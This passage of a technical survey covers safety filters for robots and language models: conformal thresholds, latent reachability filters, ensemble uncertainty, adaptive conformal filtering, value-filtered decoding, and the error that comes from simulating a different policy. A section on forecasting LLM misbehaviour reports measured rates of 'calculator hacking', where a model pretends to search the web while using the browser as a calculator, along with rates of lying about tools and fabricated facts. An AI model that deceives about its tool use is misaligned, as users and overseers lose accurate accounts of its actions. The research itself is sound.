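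A demonstration of robust conformal prediction used the simulated altitude of an F-16, with slightly more noise at deployment than during calibration. The shift was at most 0.142, and the target was 80% coverage from 2,000 calibration flights. Ordinary conformal prediction takes the 1,601st smallest error, while the robust version takes the 1,885th. With both methods applied directly to the safety score, only the robust version reached 80% coverage.

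ε is hard to find. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues estimated it by comparing smoothed histograms of errors from both distributions. This requires data from the deployed system, and the estimate may be lower than the true shift.

The disagreement test provides another way to set a threshold for the deployed policy. If two policies disagree in at most 0.8% of episodes, the distributions of their paths in the same environment differ by at most 0.8%. The designer can then set the threshold from errors recorded while the surrogate acts, as long as they use ε = 0.8%. The 95% confidence in the 0.8% bound also applies to the threshold.

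### From an average to individual states

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) gives a clear example of an average that hides a dangerous group of cases. A simulated car approaches a person crossing the road, who may be on foot or on a Segway. The filter keeps a belief about which it is and where the person is heading, and it ignores movements that are implausible under that belief. This lets the car drive less cautiously, but it is dangerous if the belief is wrong.

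Hu ran 20,000 simulated encounters against an opponent trained to cause collisions, and 438 ended in a safety violation. The binomial formula given earlier, with a much stricter confidence level, gave a certified average safety of 97.34%. In 475 encounters the person moved in a way the filter had ruled out, and 338 of those (71%) were unsafe. Of the other encounters, 0.5% were unsafe.

Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the belief would hold up. The car uses the filter only where the classifier predicts that it will, and elsewhere it hands control to the driver or switches to a more conservative filter. The classifier rejected 4.67% of test states. In the states it accepted, 107 of 20,000 encounters were unsafe, which raised the certified level to 99.21%.

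An office agent's filter could work the same way, using the surrogate only for kinds of task where it has matched the agent well and referring the rest to a person. The certificate would still be an average over the states where the filter uses the surrogate. Hu's proof also assumes that the filter doesn't change how encounters unfold, and Hu acknowledges that this may not hold when people react to the car.

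Calibration cannot give a separate guarantee for every state without further assumptions. Most states appear in the data once or never, so the designer has to assume something about how risk in one state relates to risk in another.

#### Making the surrogate overestimate danger

A filter stays safe when its surrogate overestimates danger, so only underestimates need a bound. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020) apply this idea to braking distances in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*. They replace the full simulation, which needs too much computing power to run on board, with a neural network. They then add a fixed amount to the network's output, chosen so that the shifted prediction underestimates the simulated distance only with a small, bounded probability. Because the shift makes predictions less accurate, they also train the network with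 a loss function designed for the shift.

This guarantee is again an average over situations. Gauffriau, Ducoffe and Malgouyres (2021) obtain a guarantee for every input in a given range by assuming that the reference function is monotone. If braking distance always increases with speed, an upper bound on the distance at 70 metres per second also holds at every lower speed. The risk of a leak might likewise increase with the number of people who can open a folder, but the possible wordings of an email have no natural order.

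Braking distance is also easier to measure, because engineers can read it directly from the full simulation. The risk in one of the office agent's states is a probability, and each run shows only whether harm occurred. Even a rough estimate from 500 runs per state would take about 500,000 runs of the deployed agent for 999 calibration states.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, reports the largest published test of this kind of forecast. It uses the policy that will be deployed instead of a surrogate. The researchers take conversations that users had with an older model, remove the older model's last response, and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checks the replacement for misbehaviour.

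For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the production data. The table gives rates per 100,000 responses for four of them.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Actual rate | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
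| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 for its forecasts across several models, with the largest errors roughly ten times greater. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, was too low by a factor of 21 and got the direction of change wrong.

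Overall, the simulation predicted rates about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more useful when rates changed, giving the better forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues also separated two sources of error by repeating the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Using conversations from the older model caused less error than differences between the simulated and production environments. If the simulated environment had matched production exactly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

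That is encouraging for anyone who must use states from another policy's runs. However, each simulation covered a single response, so the new model could not move the conversation into states the old one had never reached. An office agent that takes 20 steps can reach such states at many points in its run.

Tools make the environment harder to reproduce. In a separate test with 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tools' replies. A GPT-5.4-based judge, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, at first mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only network services.

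The office agent has a predicted risk of 0.2% and a limit of 1%, so its real risk could be up to 5 times the prediction without exceeding the limit. Most of the chat forecasts were off by a factor of 5 or less, but an error factor of 21 would mean a real risk of 4.2%. OpenAI warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Exchangeability is also fragile in the production data. The typical variation in misbehaviour rates during one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may explain part of the variation within a deployment. A threshold calibrated on one month's traffic may therefore be wrong the next month, even if the model stays the same.

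## Filters built on learned simulators and their checks for unfamiliar states

Engineers can't write exact equations for how an open bag of sweets behaves in a robot's gripper, so a filter for such a task needs a simulator learned from recordings. Approximate model-based shielding used a learned world model to simulate the task policy. Most of the filters below instead use such a model to compute whether the robot could still avoid harm. They also need to recognise situations the recordings don't cover, because the simulator's predictions there may be badly wrong.

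A world model's encoder compresses the current camera images, often together with the robot's joint positions, into a list of numbers called a latent state. Its transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, so a rollout can continue for many steps without generating images. A separate classifier gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the scene looks safe and negative if the harm is already visible.

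### The value of the best avoidance

The margin describes only the present. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, extends it to the future by computing the worst margin the system will meet if it avoids failure as well as it can. For a deterministic model f, this value satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(f(z,a))\}.$$

The maximum selects the best avoiding action, and the minimum keeps the worst margin along the way. If V is negative, every sequence of actions ends in failure. The drone in the earlier example has a margin of 12 metres, measured as distance to the wall, but needs 12.5 metres to stop. Its value is −0.5 metres if it can only brake, and positive if it can also turn into the side corridor in time.

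In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) carry out this computation inside a world model and call the result a Latent Safety Filter. They use reinforcement learning to find V and an avoidance policy that tries to choose the maximising action. At runtime, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the avoidance policy acts.

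This is a backup design that uses the avoidance policy as its backup. It therefore has no policy mismatch, but errors in the world model, the classifier and the learned value remain.

Two approximations can make V too high. The first is a discount factor γ, which helps the learning converge:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(f(z,a))\}.$$

Suppose the margin is 1 until a failure and −1 from then on. If failure is unavoidable in k steps, the value is $1-2\gamma^k$. With γ = 0.98, the value becomes positive at k = 35, so a filter with a threshold of zero would treat the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. At 15 decisions per second, 35 steps is only 2.3 seconds.

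The second approximation applies to world models with random transitions, where V averages over the possible next states. If an action leads to a value of 1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, the average is 0.8, and the filter allows the action despite a 10% chance of unavoidable failure. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer could use the worst of several samples instead.

### Latent Safety Filters on a robot arm

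In the first experiment, a simulated car moved at constant speed and had to steer around a circular obstacle. The world model learned from 2,000 drives with random steering. Compared with an exact solution, the filter wrongly labelled 0.3% of all states safe and 2.1% unsafe. Its avoidance policy kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states in which safety was possible. A version trained with the true positions and dynamics did so from 246.

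Nakamura and colleagues then trained a world model on drives that never turned right. The new filter marked states as unsafe when turning right was the only way to avoid the obstacle. It was too cautious because the training data did not include that escape route.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. Across 50 starting positions, the filter cut failures from 36% to 20% and raised successes from 64% to 80%. A rival filter that estimated the probability of failure was very sensitive to its threshold. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% reduced its failures from 28% to 22% but left 70% of the tasks unfinished.

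The hardware trials used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 contained random movements, 150 showed the arm lifting the bag without a spill, and 150 showed spills. People labelled the visible failures.

The same filter then supervised a human operator and two policies learned from demonstrations. The weaker policy had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the opening was sealed on the inside. With an unsealed bag, it spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills lost one Skittle each, and the fourth lost 24% of the bag's contents. The stronger policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs without the filter and one in 15 runs with it.

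These trials show that a filter can work on policies it never simulated. They are too few to establish a low failure rate, since 4 spills in 15 runs give a 95% upper limit of about 51% on the spill rate.

### When an unseen danger looks safe

Missing data about a danger has the opposite effect from missing data about an escape. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this with a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The world model's training data never shows the car entering one of them. When the actions in a rollout steer the car into that region, the model predicts that the car jumps to a safe place elsewhere. The transition model has produced a latent state like those in its training data, and the classifier correctly labels that state as safe.

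The search for the best avoidance makes this worse. If one action leads to such an impossible escape, the maximum in the value formula selects that action. The state then gets a high value, and the avoidance policy learns to take the action on the real robot.

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, treats an unreliable prediction as a second kind of failure. Its margin is

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

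where u is the uncertainty of the last predicted transition, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling constant. The margin becomes negative if the scene shows a failure or if u exceeds ε. The value calculation then works as before, so the avoidance policy learns to stay away from both.

UNISafe measures u with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same prediction task from different random starting settings. Each member predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state. UNISafe takes the entropy (a measure of spread) of the members' combined distribution and subtracts the average entropy of the individual distributions. The result is zero when all members predict the same distribution, even a broad one that reflects a random outcome, and large when they predict narrow distributions in different places.

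The threshold ε comes from conformal prediction on held-out recordings. With a chosen probability, a new run from the same source stays below ε on all but a chosen fraction of its steps. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar transitions that stay below ε, because the calibration data contain none.

In one test where the training drives never entered the forbidden zone, UNISafe correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. A detector that used only the predicted latent state, and not the action that led to it, identified 56% of the unsafe states. UNISafe's results also depended heavily on its threshold, ε. With ε raised by 0.3, it identified only 43% of the unsafe states.

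In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions. The last row is for a version that uses the plain variance of the members' predictions instead of UNISafe's uncertainty measure.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
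| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the earlier filter, but it overrode about five times as many steps. The plain-variance version had slightly fewer failures, mostly in exchange for more unfinished tasks.

As with Latent Safety Filters, the simulated policy was the avoidance policy, and the filter supervised a separate task policy. However, all 3,000 training runs in this experiment came from that task policy, so its usual states were already familiar. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues also filtered a human operator's actions and replays of 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. UNISafe failed less often than the earlier filter on the replays.

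### Disagreement as a planning constraint

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the stored-plan method of Wabersich and Zeilinger. Its filter, UPSi, replaces the original filter's model with an ensemble of five networks and requires every planned step to stay where the networks largely agree.

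For a single state variable, let σ² be the estimated variance of the system's own noise and d² the variance of the members' predictions around their average. UPSi measures certainty as

$$g=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d^2}$$

and requires it to stay above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, d² can be at most one ninth of σ². Because this is a ratio, the filter tolerates more disagreement where it estimates more noise.

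UPSi also builds a tube around the plan. The tube provably contains every state the real system can reach if three main conditions hold. The networks must not underestimate the noise, their average prediction must be correct wherever certainty is high, and the dynamics must be smooth, with known limits on how quickly they change. In a test with a pole balanced on a moving cart, where the experimenters supplied those limits, 100,000 simulated paths stayed inside the tube.

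Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler version used in the reinforcement-learning experiments loses the formal guarantee. It had no corrective feedback and checked certainty only along the central path. For a simulated drone, the tube covered only 40% of the predicted distribution. If the filter found no plan and its stored plan had run out, the learning policy's action went ahead unfiltered.

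Even so, this version had fewer safety violations than an earlier ensemble filter without a certainty constraint, especially on the cart and the drone. On the cart, it failed to find a plan 382 times during training, compared with 3,660 for the earlier filter. But on the drone, each decision took 10 to 26 seconds on average, depending on the training run.

UPSi simulates its own plan, not the later actions of the task policy it filters. That policy was still learning and changed throughout the experiment.

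### TAIL-Safe simulates the deployed policy

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, simulate the policy that will run on the robot. They reconstruct the scene from 100 photographs, which takes about 20 minutes, and run the policy there while moving objects by up to 5 centimetres, rotating them by up to 30 degrees and adding noise. This produces about 500 rollouts per task, of which around 40% fail.

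A score h(s,a) combines three things: whether the target object is in view, whether it looks like the training images, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A network changes their relative weight during the task, since the gripper has to block the camera's view at the moment of grasping. TAIL-Safe then learns

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\min\{h(s,a),\ \gamma Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\},$$

where s′ is the next state and π the deployed policy. There is no maximum over actions, so a negative value means that *this* policy will probably fail, even if another could succeed. When that happens, the filter adjusts the proposed action in small steps that increase Q, up to ten times, until Q is no longer negative.

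On the real robot, the filter raised success from 25% to 100% when picking up a sweet and from 20% to 100% when also placing it in a bowl. Ahmed and Begum report 50 runs per condition, although 25% of 50 would be 12.5 runs. With no failures in 50 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 5.8%. Within those limits, the improvement is large for tasks similar to the simulated ones, but the learned value becomes unreliable with larger displacements.

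The simulated and filtered policies were the same in these trials, so there was no mismatch when the value was learned. Ahmed and Begum also show the filter stopping a human operator who pushes the robot out of the safe region, but they give no success rates for this. Q is based on the assumption that the learned policy continues, so it does not forecast what the operator will do next.

Model error also remained. The reconstruction copies the scene's appearance and the arm's movements but not the physics of contact, and it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

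### When every member makes the same mistake

UNISafe and UPSi both use disagreement as evidence of error. Suppose E members predict the values $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_E$, their average is $\bar\mu$, and the true value is m. Then

$$\frac1E\sum_e(\mu_e-m)^2=\frac1E\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2+(\bar\mu-m)^2.$$

The left side is the members' average squared error. The first term on the right is their disagreement, which a filter can compute. The second is the error they share, and computing it requires knowing the truth. UPSi's theorem assumes that this shared error is zero wherever certainty is high.

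Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of their policy from different random starting points and tested how well disagreement between the copies' actions detects failures. Disagreement scored 0.525, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the policy was about to fail, the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. These copies predicted actions, while the ensembles in UNISafe and UPSi predict the environment's response, so the result is only indirect evidence about those filters. But the members of those ensembles also learn from shared data, which can make them agree on wrong predictions too.

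Suppose an engineer trained a world-model ensemble only on the demonstrations with sealed Skittles bags. Every member would learn that lifting a bag by its closed end spills nothing. An unsealed bag looks almost the same from outside, so their predictions would agree and the filter would allow a lift that spills the candy. Adding recordings of unsealed bags would help, but adding more members trained on the same recordings wouldn't.

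Seo and colleagues warn that a model can mispredict even a familiar transition. UNISafe's ensemble is also separate from the world model that runs the rollouts, so the ensemble's predictions can agree on a transition that the world model gets wrong.

### Adjusting the threshold from observed errors

A filter can also compare its predictions with what the cameras show after each action. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use this comparison to change how cautious a latent safety filter is while it runs. Their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering, repeats these steps:

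1. Before an action u in latent state y, the filter computes its predicted safety value, Q(y,u).
2. After the action, the filter encodes the new camera image and uses the learned value of the state actually reached to compute a corrected value, R.
3. If Q was higher than R, the filter records the difference as an overestimate. Otherwise it records zero.
4. The filter chooses an allowance q from the past overestimates, so that a fraction of about $1-\alpha_t$ of them are no larger than q.
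5. The next task action goes ahead only if its predicted value, minus q, clears the safety threshold. Otherwise the avoidance policy acts.

A miss occurs when an overestimate is larger than the allowance for that step. The filter then updates $\alpha_t$ by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and any other step raises it by 0.01. When $\alpha_t$ gets close to zero, the avoidance policy takes over regardless of the prediction.

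#### What the long-run rate promises

Even if conditions change, the theorem guarantees that the share of misses is at most α plus a term that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. For the settings above and a starting value of $\alpha_1=0.2$, the update rule allows at most 204 misses in 1,000 steps and at most 8 in 20 steps.

Meeting the average target does not bound the chance that the *next* action fails. A robot might spend 80% of its time in open corridors and 20% at blind corners. If the filter were wrong at every corner and right everywhere else, its average miss rate would still meet the 20% target. If $\alpha_t$ has risen to 1 during an easy stretch, the filter can also miss about 25 times in a row before the avoidance policy has to take over.

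The rate also covers all steps, including those on which the avoidance policy acts, so it doesn't establish Huriot and colleagues' claim that at least a fraction 1 − α of the steps using the task policy will satisfy the safety threshold. In one of their experiments with α = 0.2, the avoidance policy acted on about 424 of 1,000 steps. If 200 misses all fell on the other 576 steps, the task policy's miss rate would be about 35%.

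A miss is an error relative to the learned value, not an accident. If the learned value is too high both before and after a dangerous action, the two values agree and the filter records no miss. The theorem also doesn't show that the avoidance policy is safe.

The experiments measured safety with the same learned value. In a simulated driving task with movable obstacles, the value fell below zero on 287 of 1,000 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with the adaptive filter at α = 0.1. The car reached an average of 5.9 goals without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive filter. The filter again simulated the avoidance policy, not the separate driving policy it was filtering. Huriot and colleagues also filtered a simple steering controller in another task, and the learned value improved by a similar amount.

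#### An error seen too late

UNISafe and UPSi check for unfamiliar predictions before the robot acts, but they can miss an error that all ensemble members share. Adaptive filtering can catch some of those errors because it uses a real observation. It catches them only after the robot has acted, so the correction helps if the robot can still recover.

A designer can sometimes leave a margin for wrongly allowed steps. If a drone flies at 10 metres per second and makes ten decisions per second, each wrongly allowed step uses up one metre. A rule that starts braking one metre before the last possible point can survive one wrong decision, provided the next observation reveals the error. Surviving 25 in a row would take 25 extra metres. An action that empties the bag in one step leaves no room for such a margin, because the bag has already spilled by the time the error can be observed.

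## Filtering text with another model's predicted continuations

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, drawing one and adding it to the text. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token. A simulation can therefore reproduce the environment without error, at least until an agent calls a tool and needs a reply. This makes plain text a good setting for studying policy mismatch by itself.

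### The value of a partial text

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_{1:t}$ the first t tokens of the answer. Let r = 1 if a judge would label the finished answer safe, and r = 0 otherwise. The value of the partial text is the chance that the deployed model π finishes it safely:

$$V(y_{1:t})=P_\pi(r=1\mid x,\,y_{1:t}).$$

The value depends on the model as well as the text. Suppose an answer about locked cars begins "For educational purposes only". This opening has a high value under a model that then gives general warnings, and a low value under one that then explains how to steal the car.

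A filter that estimates V by drawing ten continuations after every token of a 500-token answer generates about 1.25 million tokens if each continuation brings the text to 500 tokens. A smaller model can write the continuations with less compute per token. Alternatively, engineers can label a large set of finished samples once and train a predictor that estimates the value of any partial text in a single step. If those samples also come from the smaller model, both methods estimate that model's value, written W below, instead of V.

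### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use such a predictor to block tokens while the deployed model writes. Their predictor is a small network that reads the deployed model's internal activations. It learned from 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled answers each, which another language model had labelled safe or unsafe. With a threshold c, the filter repeats these steps:

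1. The deployed model draws a candidate for the next token.
2. The predictor estimates the value of the text with that token added.
3. If the estimate is at least c, the filter keeps the token.
4. Otherwise the model draws 39 more candidates, and the filter keeps the first that passes.
5. If none of the 40 passes, the filter keeps the one with the highest estimate.

Among the tokens that pass, the deployed model's relative probabilities stay the same.

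#### Why some next token always passes

With exact values, the filter can't get stuck once the current value is at least c. The current value is the average of the next ones, weighted by the deployed model's own probabilities:

$$V(y_{1:t})=\sum_{y_{t+1}}\pi(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{1:t})\,V(y_{1:t+1}).$$

If the average of the next values is at least c, at least one of them must be at least c. This is the text version of recursive feasibility, the property that kept a usable plan available to the predictive safety filter.

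Theorem 3.2 of the paper uses the same average to show that filtering never lowers the chance of a safe ending. The proof works backwards from the finished text, where nothing remains to filter. At each earlier step, the filter removes only tokens with values below c, while the average is at least c, so removing them cannot lower the average. For example, if the model draws a token of value 0.8 with probability 80% and one of value 0.3 with probability 20%, the current value is 0.7. With c = 0.5, the filter removes the lower-valued token and the value rises to 0.8. The proof also accounts for the filter staying on, although V is calculated for an unfiltered continuation.

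A corollary guarantees that the chance of a safe ending is at least c from every text the filter can reach. With exact values, the filter does much better than this, because a finished text has value 1 or 0 and so any positive threshold passes only safe endings. As long as at least one first token passes, every answer the filter completes is safe by the judge's standard.

#### What the experiments found

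The table shows the share of answers that the judge labelled harmless on three sets of prompts. Controlled decoding is an earlier method that makes high-value tokens more likely without blocking any. The last column gives the share of answers that value filtering left unchanged at the same settings.

| Prompts | No filter | Value-filtered | Controlled decoding | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% | 44% |
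| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% | 12% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 31% |

Einbinder and colleagues ran controlled decoding at the mildest of its five tested settings to match the two methods' thresholds. The model that judged the results had also labelled the training data. The researchers checked 280 of its labels themselves and agreed with 91.4% of them.

If the predictor's values had been exact, every completed answer would have been harmless by this judge's standard. Its average calibration error, the gap between predicted and observed safety, was about 13 to 20 percentage points. In one published example, the unfiltered model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb, but the filtered model began to explain it.

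Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the value estimates. Even with noise twice as large as the estimates' normal variation, 87.5% to 94.5% of answers were harmless. But another model's estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction for many similar texts, and drawing more candidates doesn't average out that error.

### When the values belong to another model

Suppose a filter uses the exact value W for the smaller model. W is also an average of the values after each possible next token, but weighted by the smaller model's probabilities. The tokens that pass the filter may be ones the deployed model never samples, especially if its sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens.

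In the following example, the deployed model chooses each of two openings half the time, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Opening | Safe endings, deployed model | Safe endings, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90% | 40% |
| Disclaimer | 0% | 80% |

Without a filter, the deployed model ends safely 45% of the time. A filter that uses the deployed model's true values allows only the plain answer and then only safe endings, so the result is always safe. A filter that uses the smaller model's values reduces the chance of a safe answer to zero, because it allows only the disclaimer. After the disclaimer, every ending the deployed model can write is unsafe, so none passes and the fallback has to choose one of them.

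Theorem 3.2 assumes that some candidate always passes, but this is not guaranteed when the filter uses another model's values. If the filter refused to answer whenever no candidate passed, it would prevent the harm, but in this example it would never give an answer.

If the filter uses exact values for the smaller model, harmful text can pass only at a dead end, because the two models' values agree once the text is finished. A trained predictor can also let harmful text pass by scoring the finished text incorrectly.

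#### Raising the threshold

Suppose a designer can show that the estimate $\hat V$ is within η of the deployed model's true value for every text. If the filter requires $\hat V\ge c+\eta$, every token that passes has a true value of at least c. With c = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the threshold becomes 0.7.

The higher threshold may block every next token. A current value of at least 0.5 guarantees only that some next token has a true value of at least 0.5, and its estimate may be as low as 0.3. A token is certain to pass only if its true value is at least c + 2η, which is 0.9 here. If η were 0.3, the filter might block even a token that always leads to a safe ending.

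The filter can also pick the worse of two acceptable tokens. If their true values are 0.8 and 0.6 but their estimates are 0.6 and 0.8, only the worse token passes the threshold of 0.7. If the deployed model draws the two equally often, filtering lowers the average true value from 0.7 to 0.6, so the improvement stated in Theorem 3.2 does not occur at this step.

The average calibration error can't serve as η, because individual estimates may be much further from the truth.

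#### Limiting unnecessary changes

A designer can still control how often the filter changes an answer that was already safe. With exact values, the paper bounds this rate for a prompt that the model answers safely with probability p:

$$P(\text{filter intervenes}\mid\text{answer is safe})\le\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For p = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the limit is about 2.8%.

Einbinder and colleagues use conformal calibration instead when the values are estimated. They collect safe answers from the deployed model, record the lowest estimate along each one, and set the threshold c so that few of these estimates fall below it. This works with any predictor, including one trained on another model, as long as new safe answers resemble the calibration set, but it does not limit the share of harmful answers that pass. A poor predictor needs a low threshold to avoid disrupting safe answers, which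 lets more harmful answers through.

### Speculative decoding as a measure of mismatch

The coupling argument gives one possible value for η, since V and W can differ by at most the chance that the two models' continuations diverge. Speculative decoding, which speeds up language models, shows how large that chance is. A small draft model with probabilities q proposes several tokens, and the large target model, with probabilities p, checks them all at once. The target accepts a proposed token x with probability min{1, p(x)/q(x)}. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from the part of its own distribution that the draft didn't cover. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text from the target alone.

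*Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the acceptance rate, a result it credits to work by Leviathan and colleagues in 2023:

$$\sum_x q(x)\min\Big\{1,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big\}=\sum_x\min\{p(x),q(x)\}=1-\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

The accept-or-replace rule is a maximal coupling of the two models' next tokens, so the acceptance rate measures policy mismatch per token. If the rate is 0.8 at every token, the probability that the two models agree on all of the first 20 tokens is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, so the bound on the gap between V and W is 98.8 percentage points.

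This calculation couples one token at a time, and coupling whole continuations can give a tighter bound. Suppose that at each of 20 places, the target assigns two words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the draft assigns them 40% and 60%. The distance per token is again 0.2, but the models' distributions over whole texts overlap by 37%. The bound on the value gap falls to 63 points, which is still far too loose for a filter.

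Even a very capable draft model can have a low acceptance rate. *Judge Decoding* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2025) checked full answers written by GPT-4o against Llama-405B, accepting a token only if it matched Llama's top choice. On average, only about two tokens matched before the first rejection. If every token had the same chance of acceptance, that chance would be about two-thirds, and the chance of 20 acceptances in a row would be about 0.03%.

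A designer can estimate the acceptance rate without running speculative decoding. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), total variation distance measured on fixed text predicted the acceptance rate during sampling with an average error of 1.0% to 1.3%. Acceptance rates from a running system can make the models look more similar than they are. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) points out that a rejection on a hard token ends the draft, so the later positions in a draft are reached mostly on easy tokens.

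In speculative decoding, a bad draft model only slows generation, because the target model checks every token. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tested this on four safety benchmarks with Llama and Qwen models, including draft models chosen to be adversarial. When the target always chose its most likely token, safety was not detectably different from using the target alone. The deployed policy doesn't check a surrogate's rollouts, so a filter that relies on them inherits the surrogate's errors.

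### Different words with the same outcome

Much of this token-level mismatch may not affect safety, since two models can refuse the same request in different words. Bachmann and colleagues found that Llama-405B rejected many tokens in correct answers from a smaller Llama model and in human-written Wikipedia summaries. They trained a small classifier to accept correct tokens even when they differed from Llama-405B's output. With this classifier, using the smaller model to draft text made generation up to nine times faster than with Llama-405B alone, with similar quality on a range of benchmarks.

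For a safety filter, the relevant mismatch is the gap between V and W. A designer can measure it by taking partial answers from the deployed model, sampling continuations of each from both models, and comparing the shares that a judge labels unsafe. Measuring the gap for one partial answer to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to about 770 continuations from each model. The test should concentrate on partial answers with values near the threshold, where an error changes the verdict.

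A test comparing the surrogate with the deployed model should include enough harmful requests. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) found that a small safety-tuned model's tokens matched a larger model's at clearly different rates on harmless and harmful queries.

### Moving values between models

#### Transfer Q*

*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) introduced Transfer Q*, an early method for estimating values from another model's continuations, to steer a model toward a chosen reward. The method takes ten candidate tokens, has an already trained "baseline" model write a continuation from each, scores the finished texts, and makes tokens with better scores more likely. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) called it the most prominent approximation of its kind.

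Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper limits how far the resulting text can fall short of the best possible reward:

$$\text{shortfall}\le\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho_{\mathrm{sft}})-\alpha h.$$

Here $\rho_{\mathrm{sft}}$ is the model before training on the reward, $\rho^*$ is a policy with the best possible reward, and β is the baseline's penalty for moving away from $\rho_{\mathrm{sft}}$. The last term subtracts a nonnegative quantity, so it can only reduce the bound. Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe text and 0 otherwise, and $\rho_{\mathrm{sft}}$ is safe 80% of the time. Then $\rho^*$ can be $\rho_{\mathrm{sft}}$ restricted to its safe texts, which gives a divergence of ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. With β = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 2.2 percentage points.

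The bound is this small because the theorem assumes the baseline has been trained perfectly for the reward and is therefore already almost always safe. The baseline also proposes the candidate tokens. So the theorem does not cover a small surrogate that predicts how a different deployed model will continue.

A variant of Transfer Q* handles a baseline trained for a different reward by weighting each continuation by a ratio of probabilities. The same method could correct for policy mismatch. The surrogate writes a continuation, the deployed model computes its own probability of writing the same text, and the filter weights the result by the deployed model's probability divided by the surrogate's. If the surrogate can produce every text that the deployed model can, the weighted average is correct for the deployed model. But the weights vary enormously for long texts. In the example with two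 possible words at each position, weighting requires roughly 22 times as many rollouts for 20 tokens and about 20 trillion times as many for 200.

#### Process reward models

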